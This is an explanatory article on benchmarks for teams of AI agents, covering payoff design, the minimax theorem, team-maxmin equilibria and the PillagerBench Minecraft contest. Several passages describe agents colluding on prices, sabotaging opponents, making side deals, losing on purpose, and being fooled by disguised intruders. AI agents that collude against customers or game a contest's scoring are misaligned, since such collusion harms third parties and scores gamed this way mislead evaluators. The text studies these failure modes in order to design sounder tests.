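# Benchmarks for teams of AI agents: zero-sum team contests and shared-goal planning under limits of time, energy and cost

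## What these benchmarks measure and the terms they use

Benchmarks for teams of AI agents are standardised tests in which several AI systems act in the same environment. Some set one team against another and record who wins. Others give a group a shared goal and record how much of it the group achieves before time, energy or money runs out. Earlier tests used video games and card games. Since about 2023, the agents have increasingly been language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

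An agent is an AI system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from chatbots in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*. Roughly, a chatbot receives text from a person and returns text, while an agent can also open web pages, call other software and adjust to what comes back. The environment is whatever the agent acts on directly. For a coding agent, it is a set of source files, a terminal for running commands and the tests the finished program must pass; for a game-playing agent, it is the map, the pieces and the rules. A team is a set of agents that receive the same payoff (the number the rules assign to an outcome) or work towards the same assigned goal.

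### One run from start to finish

A run is a single play-through of a test. Most runs follow a loop in which each agent observes, sends messages if the rules allow it, and acts, until the task ends and a program scores the result. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version. A program splits a body of data into equal parts and gives each agent one part and a description of the task. The agents then exchange messages for a limited number of rounds, and the program compares their final answers with the correct one.

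Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and three agents hold two numbers each: 12 and 40, 7 and 93, 55 and 18. No agent can know the answer alone. In round one, each agent sends its larger number to the other two. Messages arrive at the start of the next round, so in round two every agent can compare 40, 93 and 55 and submit 93. The score is the share of agents that submit the right answer. If one agent submits 55, the team scores 2/3. Liu and colleagues count a run as a success only when the score is 1.

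Other tests, such as *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), have no rounds. *CooperBench* gives two coding agents the same software project and assigns each a different feature to add. Each agent works on its own copy and sees only its own assignment. Either agent can send a message at any time, and the other reads it at its next step. After at most 100 actions per agent, a program merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. If conflicts prevent the merge, both agents fail.

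The round limit and the action limit are both budgets, or fixed limits on what agents may use. A budget can also cap minutes, energy, money or tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A trajectory is the full record of observations, messages and actions in one run, and researchers read trajectories to find out why a team scored as it did. Both tests use peer-to-peer teams, in which agents message each other directly and have no leader.

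### Who shares whose payoff

In a zero-sum game, such as tug-of-war, whatever one side gains the other side loses. In a shared-goal task, all agents succeed or fail together, like two people carrying a sofa. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. For example, the buyer and seller of a used car both want the sale to happen, but they want different prices.

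To share a goal, agents must rank all possible outcomes in the same order. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents that want the same prize when only one can win it. They do not share a goal, because their interests are opposed.

One test can also combine settings. A match between two teams is zero-sum between the teams and a shared-goal task within each team. But if a fixed script plays the enemy in a battle, the enemy is part of the environment, and the test is only a shared-goal task for the team under study.

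Another player's mistake can help an agent in a zero-sum game and hurt it in a shared-goal game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two small games in which an agent assumes that the other player will play perfectly. In the zero-sum game, the agent picks a move that should earn it 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the shared-goal game, the agent picks a move that should earn both players 8, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game. Assuming perfect play is therefore safe against a single opponent but risky with a partner, so an agent's record in contests is weak evidence of how well it will work with others.

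### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

The obvious shortcut would be to test each agent alone and assume that a group of good agents makes a good group. Several experiments from 2026 count against this. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, took 32 tasks that a single model should find easy and split the information for each task between two copies of the same model. They then computed a loss:

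collaboration tax = (score of one agent with all the information) − (score of two copies with part of it each)

A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.5 as a pair has a tax of 0.4. Across eleven models, the weakest lost roughly half of their solo score, and the strongest lost a smaller share. In failed runs, agents stated facts that appeared in neither half of the information, did not ask for the half they lacked, and accepted a partner's answer without working it out again.

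The single agent in this comparison is a solo baseline, which means that one agent does the whole team's work and sets the score the team has to match. Khatua and colleagues also used a solo baseline, and found that pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 25% of the CooperBench tasks, about half as many as one agent completed when it had to write both features.

Adding a strong member does not solve the problem either. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that groups of language models fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when they knew which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between everyone's views instead of following the expert, and larger teams did this more.

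*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports separate scores for basic competence and coordination. Two of the models it covers, Qwen3.5-122B and Gemma-4-26B, showed the opposite mismatch, doing better on coordination than on the basics, so individual skill is a poor guide to group performance in either direction.

Some of these numbers will soon be out of date. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and Sun and colleagues found that the tax shrank steadily as models became more capable. Current models therefore probably lose less, but only a test of the group can establish how much less.

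### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives.

Miscoordination, or coordination failure, happens when agents with the same objective get a worse result than they could have reached together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two driving models, one trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each convention works when every driver follows it. Because the experimenters chose conflicting conventions on purpose, the experiment shows that competent agents can fail in this way, but not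 how often they would on real roads.

Conflict is the corresponding failure among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. It covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without making any other agent worse off, so it doesn't require hostility. Hammond and colleagues give the example of GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models share a resource such as a lake full of fish. Each agent gains by catching more, but all of them lose if the fish die out. Even the most advanced models had a survival rate of only 54%, meaning they used up the resource in nearly half of the cases.

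Collusion is cooperation that defeats the purpose of the setting. Markets are the standard example, because customers depend on sellers competing. German petrol stations began to adopt self-adjusting pricing software widely in 2017, and in areas with two competing stations, adoption raised profit margins by 28%. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the margins and not from how the software works.

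Progress in AI will probably affect the three failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion arise from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents could make both worse. This makes any coordination score harder to interpret, because the skill that helps agents do well in a shared-goal task is also what two sellers would need to keep their prices up.

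### How the tests developed

The first widely known results came from video games and from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each agent saw only its own view of the map and could not communicate outside the game. Pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. Better aim explained some of this lead, since the agents hit with 80% of their shots and the humans with 48%, but the agents still won more often after the researchers cut their accuracy to a human level. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI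 Five, which beat the world champions at the five-a-side game Dota 2 by two games to none, in a version with 17 of the game's 117 characters. This tested teamwork less than it appears to, because five copies of one network played the five characters and received almost identical observations, so each had almost no information that its teammates lacked. Both projects also reported good results for mixed teams of humans and AI, but Carroll and colleagues raised a related objection that the advantage may have come from the AI's individual ability.

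*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) addresses the shared-information problem with 14 battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier. Each agent sees only a limited circle around its soldier and shares one reward with the rest of the army, while the game's own script controls the enemy. Within a few years, learning algorithms were winning nearly every battle. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, then trained agents that saw nothing and knew only which soldier they controlled and how much time had passed. These blind agents won as often as the sighted ones on several maps, and failed to learn a good strategy on only four. The armies started from the same positions every time, so agents could often win with a memorised sequence of moves, without reacting to their teammates. Ellis and colleagues therefore randomised the armies and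 their starting positions in the new version.

Cooperative games exposed a different weakness in agents, which often played poorly with unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, a card game for two to five people, players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited number of hints for telling each other what they hold. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found in *The Hanabi Challenge* that learning agents scored 20 or more out of 25 in two-player self-play, where they played with copies of themselves. In cross-play, with partners that had trained separately, scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored almost nothing. The agents had invented private codes, with one using colour hints to mean that a certain card was safe to throw away and another using them to point out which card to play. Carroll and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked,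 where agents that worked very well with their own copies did much worse with a simulated human partner and somewhat worse with real people. These games could show whether agents cooperated well in general or only with familiar partners, but they could not test what happens when interests diverge, because all the players share the same goal.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) filled much of that gap with more than 80 test scenarios covering all three settings. In one game, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless someone stops picking to clean the river. The agents under test play with unfamiliar players in every scenario except those where an agent plays only with copies of itself. Only the agents under test are scored. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote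 that they left out language.

The next generation of agents used language. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town of 25 language-model characters who plan their days and talk to each other. It measured how believable the characters were, so it could show social behaviour but not how well a team performed. Scored tests followed, including a contest described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), which Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues ran with several researchers who had worked on Melting Pot. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) combined shared tasks such as building in Minecraft with games of bargaining and deception, and used a language model to grade how well the agents planned and communicated. In Minecraft, a team running on Llama 3.1 70B scored 75 for coordination and 0.21 for what it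 built. Teams running on two other Llama models scored lower for coordination but higher for building, at 6.12 and 9.15.

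## Defining the payoffs of a team contest

The designer of a team contest has to decide early what each side gets for each possible result. These payoffs determine whether a team gains by scoring, wrecking the other side's work, playing for a draw or making a deal with its opponent.

### Zero-sum payoffs and the value of a game

In the simplest contest, two players choose at the same moment, and the rules give each player a payoff for every pair of choices. The game is zero-sum if the two payoffs always add up to zero. A player may also choose at random, using a set of probabilities called a mixed strategy. As von Stengel (2022) explains in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, the usual assumption is that the opponent may know these probabilities but not the resulting choice.

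Player A can work out what each mixed strategy earns on average against the opponent's best reply, and take the one with the highest guarantee. Player B can look for the strategy that holds A's average down the most. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that both searches arrive at the same number, v:

max over A's strategies of (min over B's strategies of A's average payoff) = v = min over B's strategies of (max over A's strategies of A's average payoff)

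This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game. In matching pennies, A wins 1 if two coins show the same face and loses 1 if they differ. Either player can hold the average at 0 by tossing a fair coin, so v = 0. A benchmark can use v as a reference score, because a player that averages less than v had a better strategy available.

If a contest gives a team 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, the two teams' payoffs always add up to 1. Subtracting ½ from every payoff makes the contest zero-sum. Shifting every payoff by a constant changes the contest's value by the same amount but doesn't change the best strategies.

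A two-team zero-sum game replaces each of the two players with a team. In *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, Schulman and Vazirani (2019) give every member of one team the same payoff and every member of the other team the negative of that payoff.

### Turning points into payoffs

Most games award points, and both sides can score well in the same match. The standard remedy is to pay each side its lead:

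U_A = P_A − P_B and U_B = P_B − P_A

A side's payoff U is its points P minus the other side's points. If side A beats side B by 30 to 22, A's payoff is 8 and B's is −8. The two payoffs sum to zero whatever the score. Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *PillagerBench*, a contest between teams of agents in Minecraft.

Subtracting the opponent's score makes lowering it by 5 points worth as much as earning 5, so sabotage becomes a normal strategy. A designer who doesn't want to measure sabotage has to make it impossible in the game.

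Scoring a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 is also zero-sum, but it can favor different moves than using the lead as the payoff. Suppose A trails by 2 points with one move left. A safe move gains 1 point for certain. A gamble gains 3 points one time in five and otherwise loses 5. If the payoff is the lead, the safe move gives −1 and the gamble averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−7) = −5.4, so A should play safe. If the payoff depends only on the result, the safe move still gives −1, but the gamble averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so A should gamble. The agents' instructions and the scoring program therefore need to use the same payoff. This is easy to get wrong. Schipper and colleagues, for example, define the payoff as the lead but describe the aim of their games as finishing ahead.

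### When a side is several agents

The minimax theorem treats each side as a single player. Teammates often see different parts of the map and can't tell each other everything, so they may be unable to act as a single player.

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, worked out what such a team can achieve against a single adversary. The teammates may agree on their probabilities beforehand, but each makes its own random choice, independently of the others. A team-maxmin strategy is the set of probabilities with the highest guaranteed average. Combined with a suitable strategy for the adversary, it forms a team-maxmin equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, restates the two main results: every finite game of this type has such an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays the team more.

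A small game shows what a team loses when its members choose independently. Two teammates and an adversary each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. The team wins if both teammates pick the same number and the adversary picks the other.

Let p and q be the probabilities that the two teammates pick 1. If the adversary picks 0, the team wins when both teammates pick 1, which has probability pq. If the adversary picks 1, the team needs two 0s, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). An adversary who knows p and q goes for the smaller of the two, so the team can count on

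g = min{pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)}

The square of the smaller number can't exceed the product of both, so

g² ≤ pq(1 − p)(1 − q) = p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) ≤ ¼ × ¼ = 1/16

The last step holds because x(1 − x) is never more than ¼. Hence g ≤ ¼, and the team reaches ¼ with p = q = ½. The team does worse if both teammates favour the same number. With p = q = 0.7, they match 58% of the time instead of 50%, but the adversary picks 1 and the team wins only 9% of the time.

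If the teammates toss one coin that the adversary can't see, and both pick 1 on heads and 0 on tails, they always match. They differ from the adversary half of the time, so they win ½ on average. No strategy can guarantee them more, because the adversary can also pick by tossing a fair coin, and then the teammates win half of the time if they match and never if they don't.

The coin has to stay hidden from the adversary, who would otherwise copy it. The team would then never win, which is worse than not coordinating at all. But the teammates don't need a chat channel to share a coin. Farina (2021), who derives both figures for an equivalent game in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, notes that they could feed a common signal, such as a clock, into a random number generator. Teammates may therefore still be able to coordinate with the chat switched off.

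### What the missing coin does to a score

Without a shared coin, the team game no longer has a single value. If the team has to reveal its probabilities first, it can guarantee a win rate of only ¼. If the adversary has to reveal its probabilities first, its best choice is a fair coin, and the teammates can then win ½ of the time by both always picking 0. A team's win rate therefore depends partly on which side can adapt. A team that always plays 0 wins half its matches against a fixed script that picks at random, but an opponent that learns from earlier matches would beat it every time.

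The effect can be larger when both sides are teams. In one of Schulman and Vazirani's games, a side whose members all pick the same number beats a side whose members don't. If both sides' members agree, the sides play matching pennies, and if neither side's members agree, they draw. Payoffs range from −1 to 1, and two perfectly coordinated sides would average 0. Without a shared coin, the side that reveals its probabilities first loses an average of ½ with two members per side and ¾ with three.

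A team can also get stuck below ¼. Suppose all three players in the coin example always pick 0. The team never wins, but no player gains by switching to 1 alone, because that only breaks the match. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) prove in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that a team's worst equilibrium can be infinitely worse than its best in this sense, even with two teammates and two actions each. Agents that improve by adjusting one at a time could get stuck in this kind of coordination failure.

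Basilico and colleagues also show that a shared random draw can multiply the team's guaranteed payoff by at most m^(n−2), where n is the number of players, including the adversary, m is the number of actions each player has, and payoffs run from 0 to 1. In the coin example the limit is 2^(3−2) = 2, which matches the increase from ¼ to ½. The limit grows quickly with team size. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) describes a game that the team wins only if every member picks the adversary's action. With four teammates and three actions, the team can guarantee 1/3 with a shared draw and 1/81 without one.

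These are worst cases, though. In Celli and Gatti's randomly generated games, teams lost very little by being unable to communicate. A designer who wants communication to matter probably has to design the game so that it does.

### Agreeing before play and talking during it

A shared coin is the simplest form of coordination agreed before play. Farina describes the general case as a stack of envelopes, each with a complete plan for every teammate. The team secretly draws one just before the start and follows it. The two defenders in a hand of bridge can similarly agree on a system beforehand but can't talk during the hand. Farina, Celli and colleagues note in *Ex ante coordination in team games* that teammates can use such a plan to pass information during play, because they can agree in advance that a visible move means, for example, that a player holds a certain card.

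But a plan agreed in advance can't pass on what a teammate learns during play. Suppose the coin example has a third teammate, a lookout, who sees the adversary's pick before the others choose but makes no pick. If the lookout can send a private message, the team wins every time. With only a coin tossed in advance, it wins half the time, and with neither, a quarter of the time. More communication never lowers the best result a team can guarantee, although real agents may use it badly.

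Communication also makes the best result easier to calculate. A team that can talk privately throughout the contest is in effect one player, so linear programming, a standard method, can find the value efficiently. The calculation is very hard in general when teammates choose independently. A small contest can therefore have an exact par score if the team has an open channel, but often can't without one.

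### When opposing sides can both gain from a deal

The contest is meant to test coordination within a team, so a deal between opposing teams would make the result meaningless. Strictly zero-sum payoffs rule out any deal that benefits both teams. Their payoffs add up to zero for every result, so a change that raises A's payoff by 3 lowers B's by 3. Taking turns to win doesn't benefit both teams either, because their average payoffs also add up to zero.

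A contest can fail to be zero-sum even when the two sides rank the results in opposite orders. Suppose a league gives 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Team A prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, and team B ranks the same results in reverse. Yet if they are heading for a draw, both would do better to decide the winner by a coin toss, which would give each an average of 1.5 points instead of 1. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves that the sides' preferences must also be opposed over random mixtures of results. When they are, the game is zero-sum apart from the scale of the payoffs. This league would meet that condition if a win earned 2 points instead of 3.

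Even when each match is properly zero-sum between two teams, a deal can become worthwhile in three ways.

Two sides in a contest can both gain if a third party bears the loss. Farina and colleagues give the example of poker, where all the players but one can team up against the last and share the winnings. The same can happen in a three-team points game. Suppose each team's payoff is its score minus the average of the other two scores. If every team scores 10 points, each gets 0. If A and B leave each other alone and jointly hold C to 4 points, they get 10 − 7 = 3 each, and C gets −6. The third party can also be outside the game. If each side's payoff is its lead minus its own bill for tokens, two evenly matched sides both gain by doing nothing and accepting a draw, at the expense of the company that sells the tokens. A fixed token budget avoids this problem because unspent tokens are worth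 nothing.

Individual rewards can have the same effect, because teammates then no longer share a single payoff. Suppose a designer rewards each agent with the team's lead plus half a point for every point that agent scores, perhaps to discourage laziness. Two opposing agents can then agree to let each other score. If each scores 4 extra points, the lead stays the same and each gains a bonus of 2. The score is then a poor measure of how well either team defends.

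Tournament standings can give a team a reason to lose a match. Suppose team A has already qualified for the next round, where the group winner will face an opponent that A beats 30% of the time and the runner-up will face one that A beats 70% of the time. A then benefits from losing today's match if the loss drops it to second place. If its opponent, team B, needs a win to qualify, both teams want B to win, and a third team is eliminated as a result. A schedule fixed in advance stops teams from choosing their opponents, but teams that care about rank can still trade results to hurt a rival. Leaving the standings out of the prompt is an easy precaution, since agents can't act on standings they don't know about.

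### Why competing for customers is different

Two sellers competing for the same customers usually aren't in a zero-sum game. Suppose each drink costs its seller $1, and 100 customers each buy one drink from the cheaper seller, as long as the price is no more than $3. If the sellers' prices are equal, each gets 50 customers.

| Prices | Profit of seller A | Profit of seller B | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
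| Both charge $3 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| A charges $2.50, B charges $3 | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| Both charge $2.50 | $75 | $75 | $150 |

Whatever B charges, A earns more at $2.50 than at $3, and the same goes for B. If they set prices separately, they earn $75 each. If they agreed to charge $3, they would earn $100 each, and the customers, the third party here, would pay the extra $50. Schulman and Vazirani use competing firms to motivate their theory. They accept that such competition need not be zero-sum, but consider zero-sum often a reasonable approximation. The approximation works best when the competitors' total payoff hardly changes, as when prices are fixed and sellers compete only for market share.

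A designer could make the market zero-sum by scoring each seller by its profit minus its rival's. Both sellers would then score 0 whether they both charged $3 or $2.50, so they would gain nothing by fixing prices. But a seller would also benefit from giving up $10 of profit to reduce its rival's by $20, which is a poor model of running a business. The test also could not be used to measure whether the agents would collude when it was profitable. Price games that measure collusion need a total payoff that can change, and so does a contest between simulated businesses, such as Vending-Bench Arena, if it is to resemble a real market.

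### A checklist of payoff choices

The middle column gives the answer for the payoffs as written, before any outside rewards.

| Payoff | Can opposing sides both gain from a deal? | Behaviour to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Own points only | Yes | Sides ignore each other, or help each other when it is cheap |
| Lead in points | No | Sabotage counts as much as scoring, and the leader keeps adding points |
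| Win, draw or loss at +1, 0, −1 | No | The side behind gambles, and the side ahead protects its lead |
| 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw | Yes | Sides trade wins instead of drawing |
| Lead minus own costs | Yes | Both sides save effort and settle for a draw |
| Lead in points after subtracting each side's costs | No | Each side tries to make the other waste its money |
| Team payoff plus personal bonuses | Yes | Agents compete with teammates for points and make deals with opponents |
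| Score minus the average of two or more rivals | Yes | Some teams gang up on another |
| Place in a tournament | Yes | Teams lose on purpose to get an easier opponent or help an ally |
| Profit | Yes | Sellers undercut each other or fix prices |
| Market share | No, with two sellers | Sellers price below cost to win customers |

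## Building a contest between two teams

After settling the payoffs, a designer must decide how many agents play, what they can see and say, how time passes, what they may do to the other side, whom they face and what they may remember. PillagerBench, the Minecraft contest in which each side's payoff is its lead over the other, is a good example because Schipper and colleagues built the games, the opponents and a team of agents to play against those opponents.

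### The two games of PillagerBench

PillagerBench is set in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather blocks, place them and turn them into other things. Two teams of two agents, red and blue, compete in two-minute rounds. The agents act by writing short programs, which can call ready-made actions such as mining a block or handing an item to another player.

In Mushroom War, each team has an area with 12 mushroom blocks and 12 slime blocks. Breaking a mushroom block yields up to two mushrooms, worth one point each, and only mushrooms from a team's own area count. Slime always grows back after a random delay, but mushrooms grow back only while the area has seven or fewer slime blocks, so a team has to keep clearing slime while it harvests. The game mainly tests how well a team's two agents divide the work, since one of them wastes its time whenever both go for the same block.

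In Dash & Dine, both teams gather ingredients from the same small farms, turn them into food and hand the food to a waiter, earning more points for more filling dishes. Each team can score with only three types of food, so delivering a low-scoring type early uses up one of the three. Sweet berries need no preparation, but a pumpkin pie takes a pumpkin, an egg and sugar cane, and cooking in a furnace takes ten seconds per item. The agents have to plan several steps ahead and change the plan if their opponents have already taken or destroyed a crop.

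### Team size and roles

Two agents per side is the smallest team size, and it keeps the trajectories short enough to read. Larger teams can change what a contest measures. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) set two or four intruders against four defenders, with language models directing both sides. The intruders succeeded if one of them entered the defended area within 40 seconds. Pairs succeeded in 35 of 450 episodes and groups of four in 196 of 450, and most of the difference between good and bad defending teams appeared in the larger game. When one side nearly always wins, the results can't separate a good team from a poor one, so it's worth trying several team sizes first.

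The designer can also give teammates different abilities. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a five-against-five fighting game with five types of character, meant mainly for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The Priest can heal but can't attack, and the Mage hits hardest but has the least health, so each depends on its teammates. In Mushroom War, by contrast, either agent can do both jobs, so a partner adds speed but no new ability.

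### What agents see and say

PillagerBench agents receive text about nearby blocks and creatures, their own inventory and health, and the game's chat. The chat is public and includes an automatic message whenever an agent uses a ready-made action, so each team can follow much of what the other is doing. A team's main secret is the plan it makes before the clock starts. If a teammate changes that plan in the chat, the opponents see the change too.

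In the party game Werewolf, the werewolves know each other, but the villagers don't know who their teammates are. The werewolves kill a player every night, and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out by day. Zhu and colleagues' MultiAgentBench includes a version in which some villagers have special powers. The seer checks one player's identity each night, the guard protects someone, and the witch has an antidote and a poison. The environment relays all messages, so agents can't talk privately when the rules forbid it.

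Logging what each agent knew, as well as what it did, helps explain why a team lost. In one game played by GPT-4o agents, the seer identified a werewolf on the first night but told nobody. The witch then kept the antidote when the werewolves attacked the seer, and the villagers lost. From the result alone, the loss would look like a failure to identify werewolves. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier to check in its own Werewolf game by recording which players may see each event.

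Messages between agents don't always help. *BattleAgentBench* is a turn-based tank game with a two-against-two stage in which each side tries to destroy the other's base. There, a team running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.3 with messages and 4.3 without. But across this stage and two others, eight of the nine weakest models had higher average scores without messages. The experiment removed messages from every agent, including the opponents, so finding out which side caused the change would require removing them from one side at a time.

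### Real time or turns

PillagerBench runs in real time. Crops grow and opponents keep harvesting while a model writes its next program, so faster models have an advantage. A model's score can also depend on which company's servers run it. *ROAR* (2026), a multiplayer shooting game for agents, mainly tests how agents handle this time pressure, on the grounds that other players don't wait in realistic settings.

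Designers can instead pause the game while agents think. Ullah and colleagues did this during every call to a language model and counted each call as 0.1 seconds of game time. The actual calls took a median of 2.0 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 5.7 seconds with GPT-6.1 Sol. Without the pause, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol could have made about seven decisions in a 40-second episode instead of 40. Turn-based games also don't count thinking time. Designers can pause the clock to compare agents' decisions, or leave it running to test whether the agents could do the job live.

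### What a team may do to its opponents

In Mushroom War, a team can break its opponents' mushroom blocks or place slime in their area. If the opponents have cleared their slime down to six blocks, adding two brings the total to eight, which stops the mushrooms from growing back. Breaking blocks takes time, and the opponents can probably pick up some of the mushrooms that fall out, so it works less well than one might expect. When Schipper and colleagues played their scripted teams against each other, the team that never sabotaged scored the most points.

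They measure sabotage by comparing the opponents' score with what they earn when nobody gets in their way:

sabotage = (opponents' average score against an idle team) − (opponents' average score against this team)

If a scripted team averages 16 points against an idle team and 13 against the team under test, the sabotage score is 3. A team can raise this score without intending harm, because picking the melons first also lowers its opponents' score.

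Deception is another form of interference. In a further experiment, Ullah and colleagues gave the defenders a picture of everything in the air, including birds and civilian drones, then replaced the pictures of the intruders with ones of drones built from stuffed birds. Defenders running on GPT-6.1 Sol, with full control over their priorities, dismissed 59% of these intruders, up from 1% without the disguise. A one-sentence warning that some intruders might look like birds reduced this to 0%. The experiment covered only five starting positions, but the effect is large enough that a designer should decide deliberately whether to tell agents which tricks to expect.

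### Choosing the opponents

PillagerBench comes with eight scripted teams that play, plus an idle team for each game.

| Game | Script | How it scores | How it sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War | Passive | Clears slime and harvests | Doesn't |
| Mushroom War | Balanced | Same | Breaks mushrooms |
| Mushroom War | Slimy | Same | Places slime |
| Mushroom War | Aggressive | Same | Does both |
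| Dash & Dine | Berries | Sweet berries | Replaces potatoes and beetroots with berry bushes |
| Dash & Dine | Cake and beetroot | Cakes and beetroot soup | Replaces melon and pumpkin stems with beetroots |
| Dash & Dine | Melon and pumpkin | Melons and pumpkin pies | Doesn't |
| Dash & Dine | Potato and cookie | Baked potatoes and cookies | Replaces berry bushes with potatoes, and carrots with wheat |

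Scripts cost almost nothing to run and never change, so every new system faces the same opponents. They also differ enough that different strategies work against different scripts. The berries script is the best in Dash & Dine and loses only to the potato and cookie script, which destroys its opponent's bushes.

A fixed language model can fill the same role, but its strength matters. *BattleAgentBench* uses the small model Yi-1.5-9B as the standard opponent. When that model played alone and only had to drive to a base, it covered about 10% of the distance, so a good score against it is weak evidence of skill. Zhu and colleagues used a stronger opponent for Werewolf, with GPT-4o always playing the werewolves. The villagers won 1% of full games with Llama 3.1 8B and 35% with Llama 3.3 70B. When GPT-4o played both sides, the villagers won 25%. Because the game is uneven, 25% is a better baseline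 for equally skilled teams than 50%.

Even a game that looks symmetrical can favour one side. The berry bushes in Dash & Dine are closer to the blue team's start, and Schipper and colleagues compute their scores for the red team. Hawili and colleagues avoid this bias by mirroring the two halves of every map and playing each tournament game twice, with the teams swapping ends.

### Learning between rounds

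A contest measures how well agents play against unfamiliar opponents if they start every match with an empty memory, and also how well they learn if they can keep notes between matches. PillagerBench allows notes and has each system play the same opponent five times in a row.

Learning is hard to measure in a contest because a team can improve without winning more often if its opponents improve too. LLM Skirmish's *An Adversarial In-Context Learning Benchmark* (2026) tests language models in a one-against-one strategy game. Each model writes a program that plays the match, then reads the results and revises the program for the next of five rounds. To test early and late versions against the same field, the developers pooled all 125 programs from their tournaments and simulated every pairing. The win rate rose between the first and last rounds for four of the five models, by 20% for Claude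 Opus 4.5 and 6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 3 Pro's first programs won 70% of their matches, but its later ones won only 15%, possibly because it had filled its working memory with old match reports.

### TactiCrafter and its results

Schipper and colleagues also built TactiCrafter, a team of agents for PillagerBench. Before each episode, a tactics module writes a plan of up to six lines that assigns tasks to each agent. Two base agents, one per player, turn the plan into programs, run them, criticise the outcome and rewrite them if there is time. After the episode, a causal model updates a list of what each action needs and produces (making bread takes wheat, for example). An opponent model infers the other team's tactics from its chat messages. The tactics module uses both the list and the inferred tactics to write the next plan. All four parts are prompts to the same language model.

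The two baselines are a team that picks random actions and a simpler team that writes both agents' programs with a single prompt before the episode. Each system played about 150 episodes. Points in Dash & Dine are divided by ten to make them comparable to points in Mushroom War.

| System | Points | Sabotage | Lead | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.33 | 0.67 | −13.66 | 15% |
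| Single prompt, GPT-4o | 11.33 | 1.41 | −2.88 | 42% |
| TactiCrafter, GPT-4o | 13.05 | 1.55 | −1.16 | 46% |
| The same without the opponent model | 11.83 | 2.32 | −1.68 | 45% |
| TactiCrafter, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.10 | 1.00 | −2.60 | 40% |
| TactiCrafter, o3-mini | 7.91 | 2.44 | −5.50 | 36% |

TactiCrafter did better than both baselines, but its advantage over the single prompt is small. Chance alone could produce a gap of four percentage points in 150 episodes. Opponents averaged about 14.2 points against either system (the system's points minus its lead), so nearly all of the advantage came from TactiCrafter's own harvesting. Every system's win rate is also inflated, because a fifth of the episodes are against an idle team. If TactiCrafter won all of those, it won only about a third of the rest.

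The extra modules added little. Removing the opponent model lowered the win rate by one point. Removing the causal model also lowered it slightly, but the average lead was better than the full system's. Most of the benefit over the single prompt may come from the plan and the chance to fix a faulty program during play. All three language models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably beat these scripts more often.

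### Team contests from 2026

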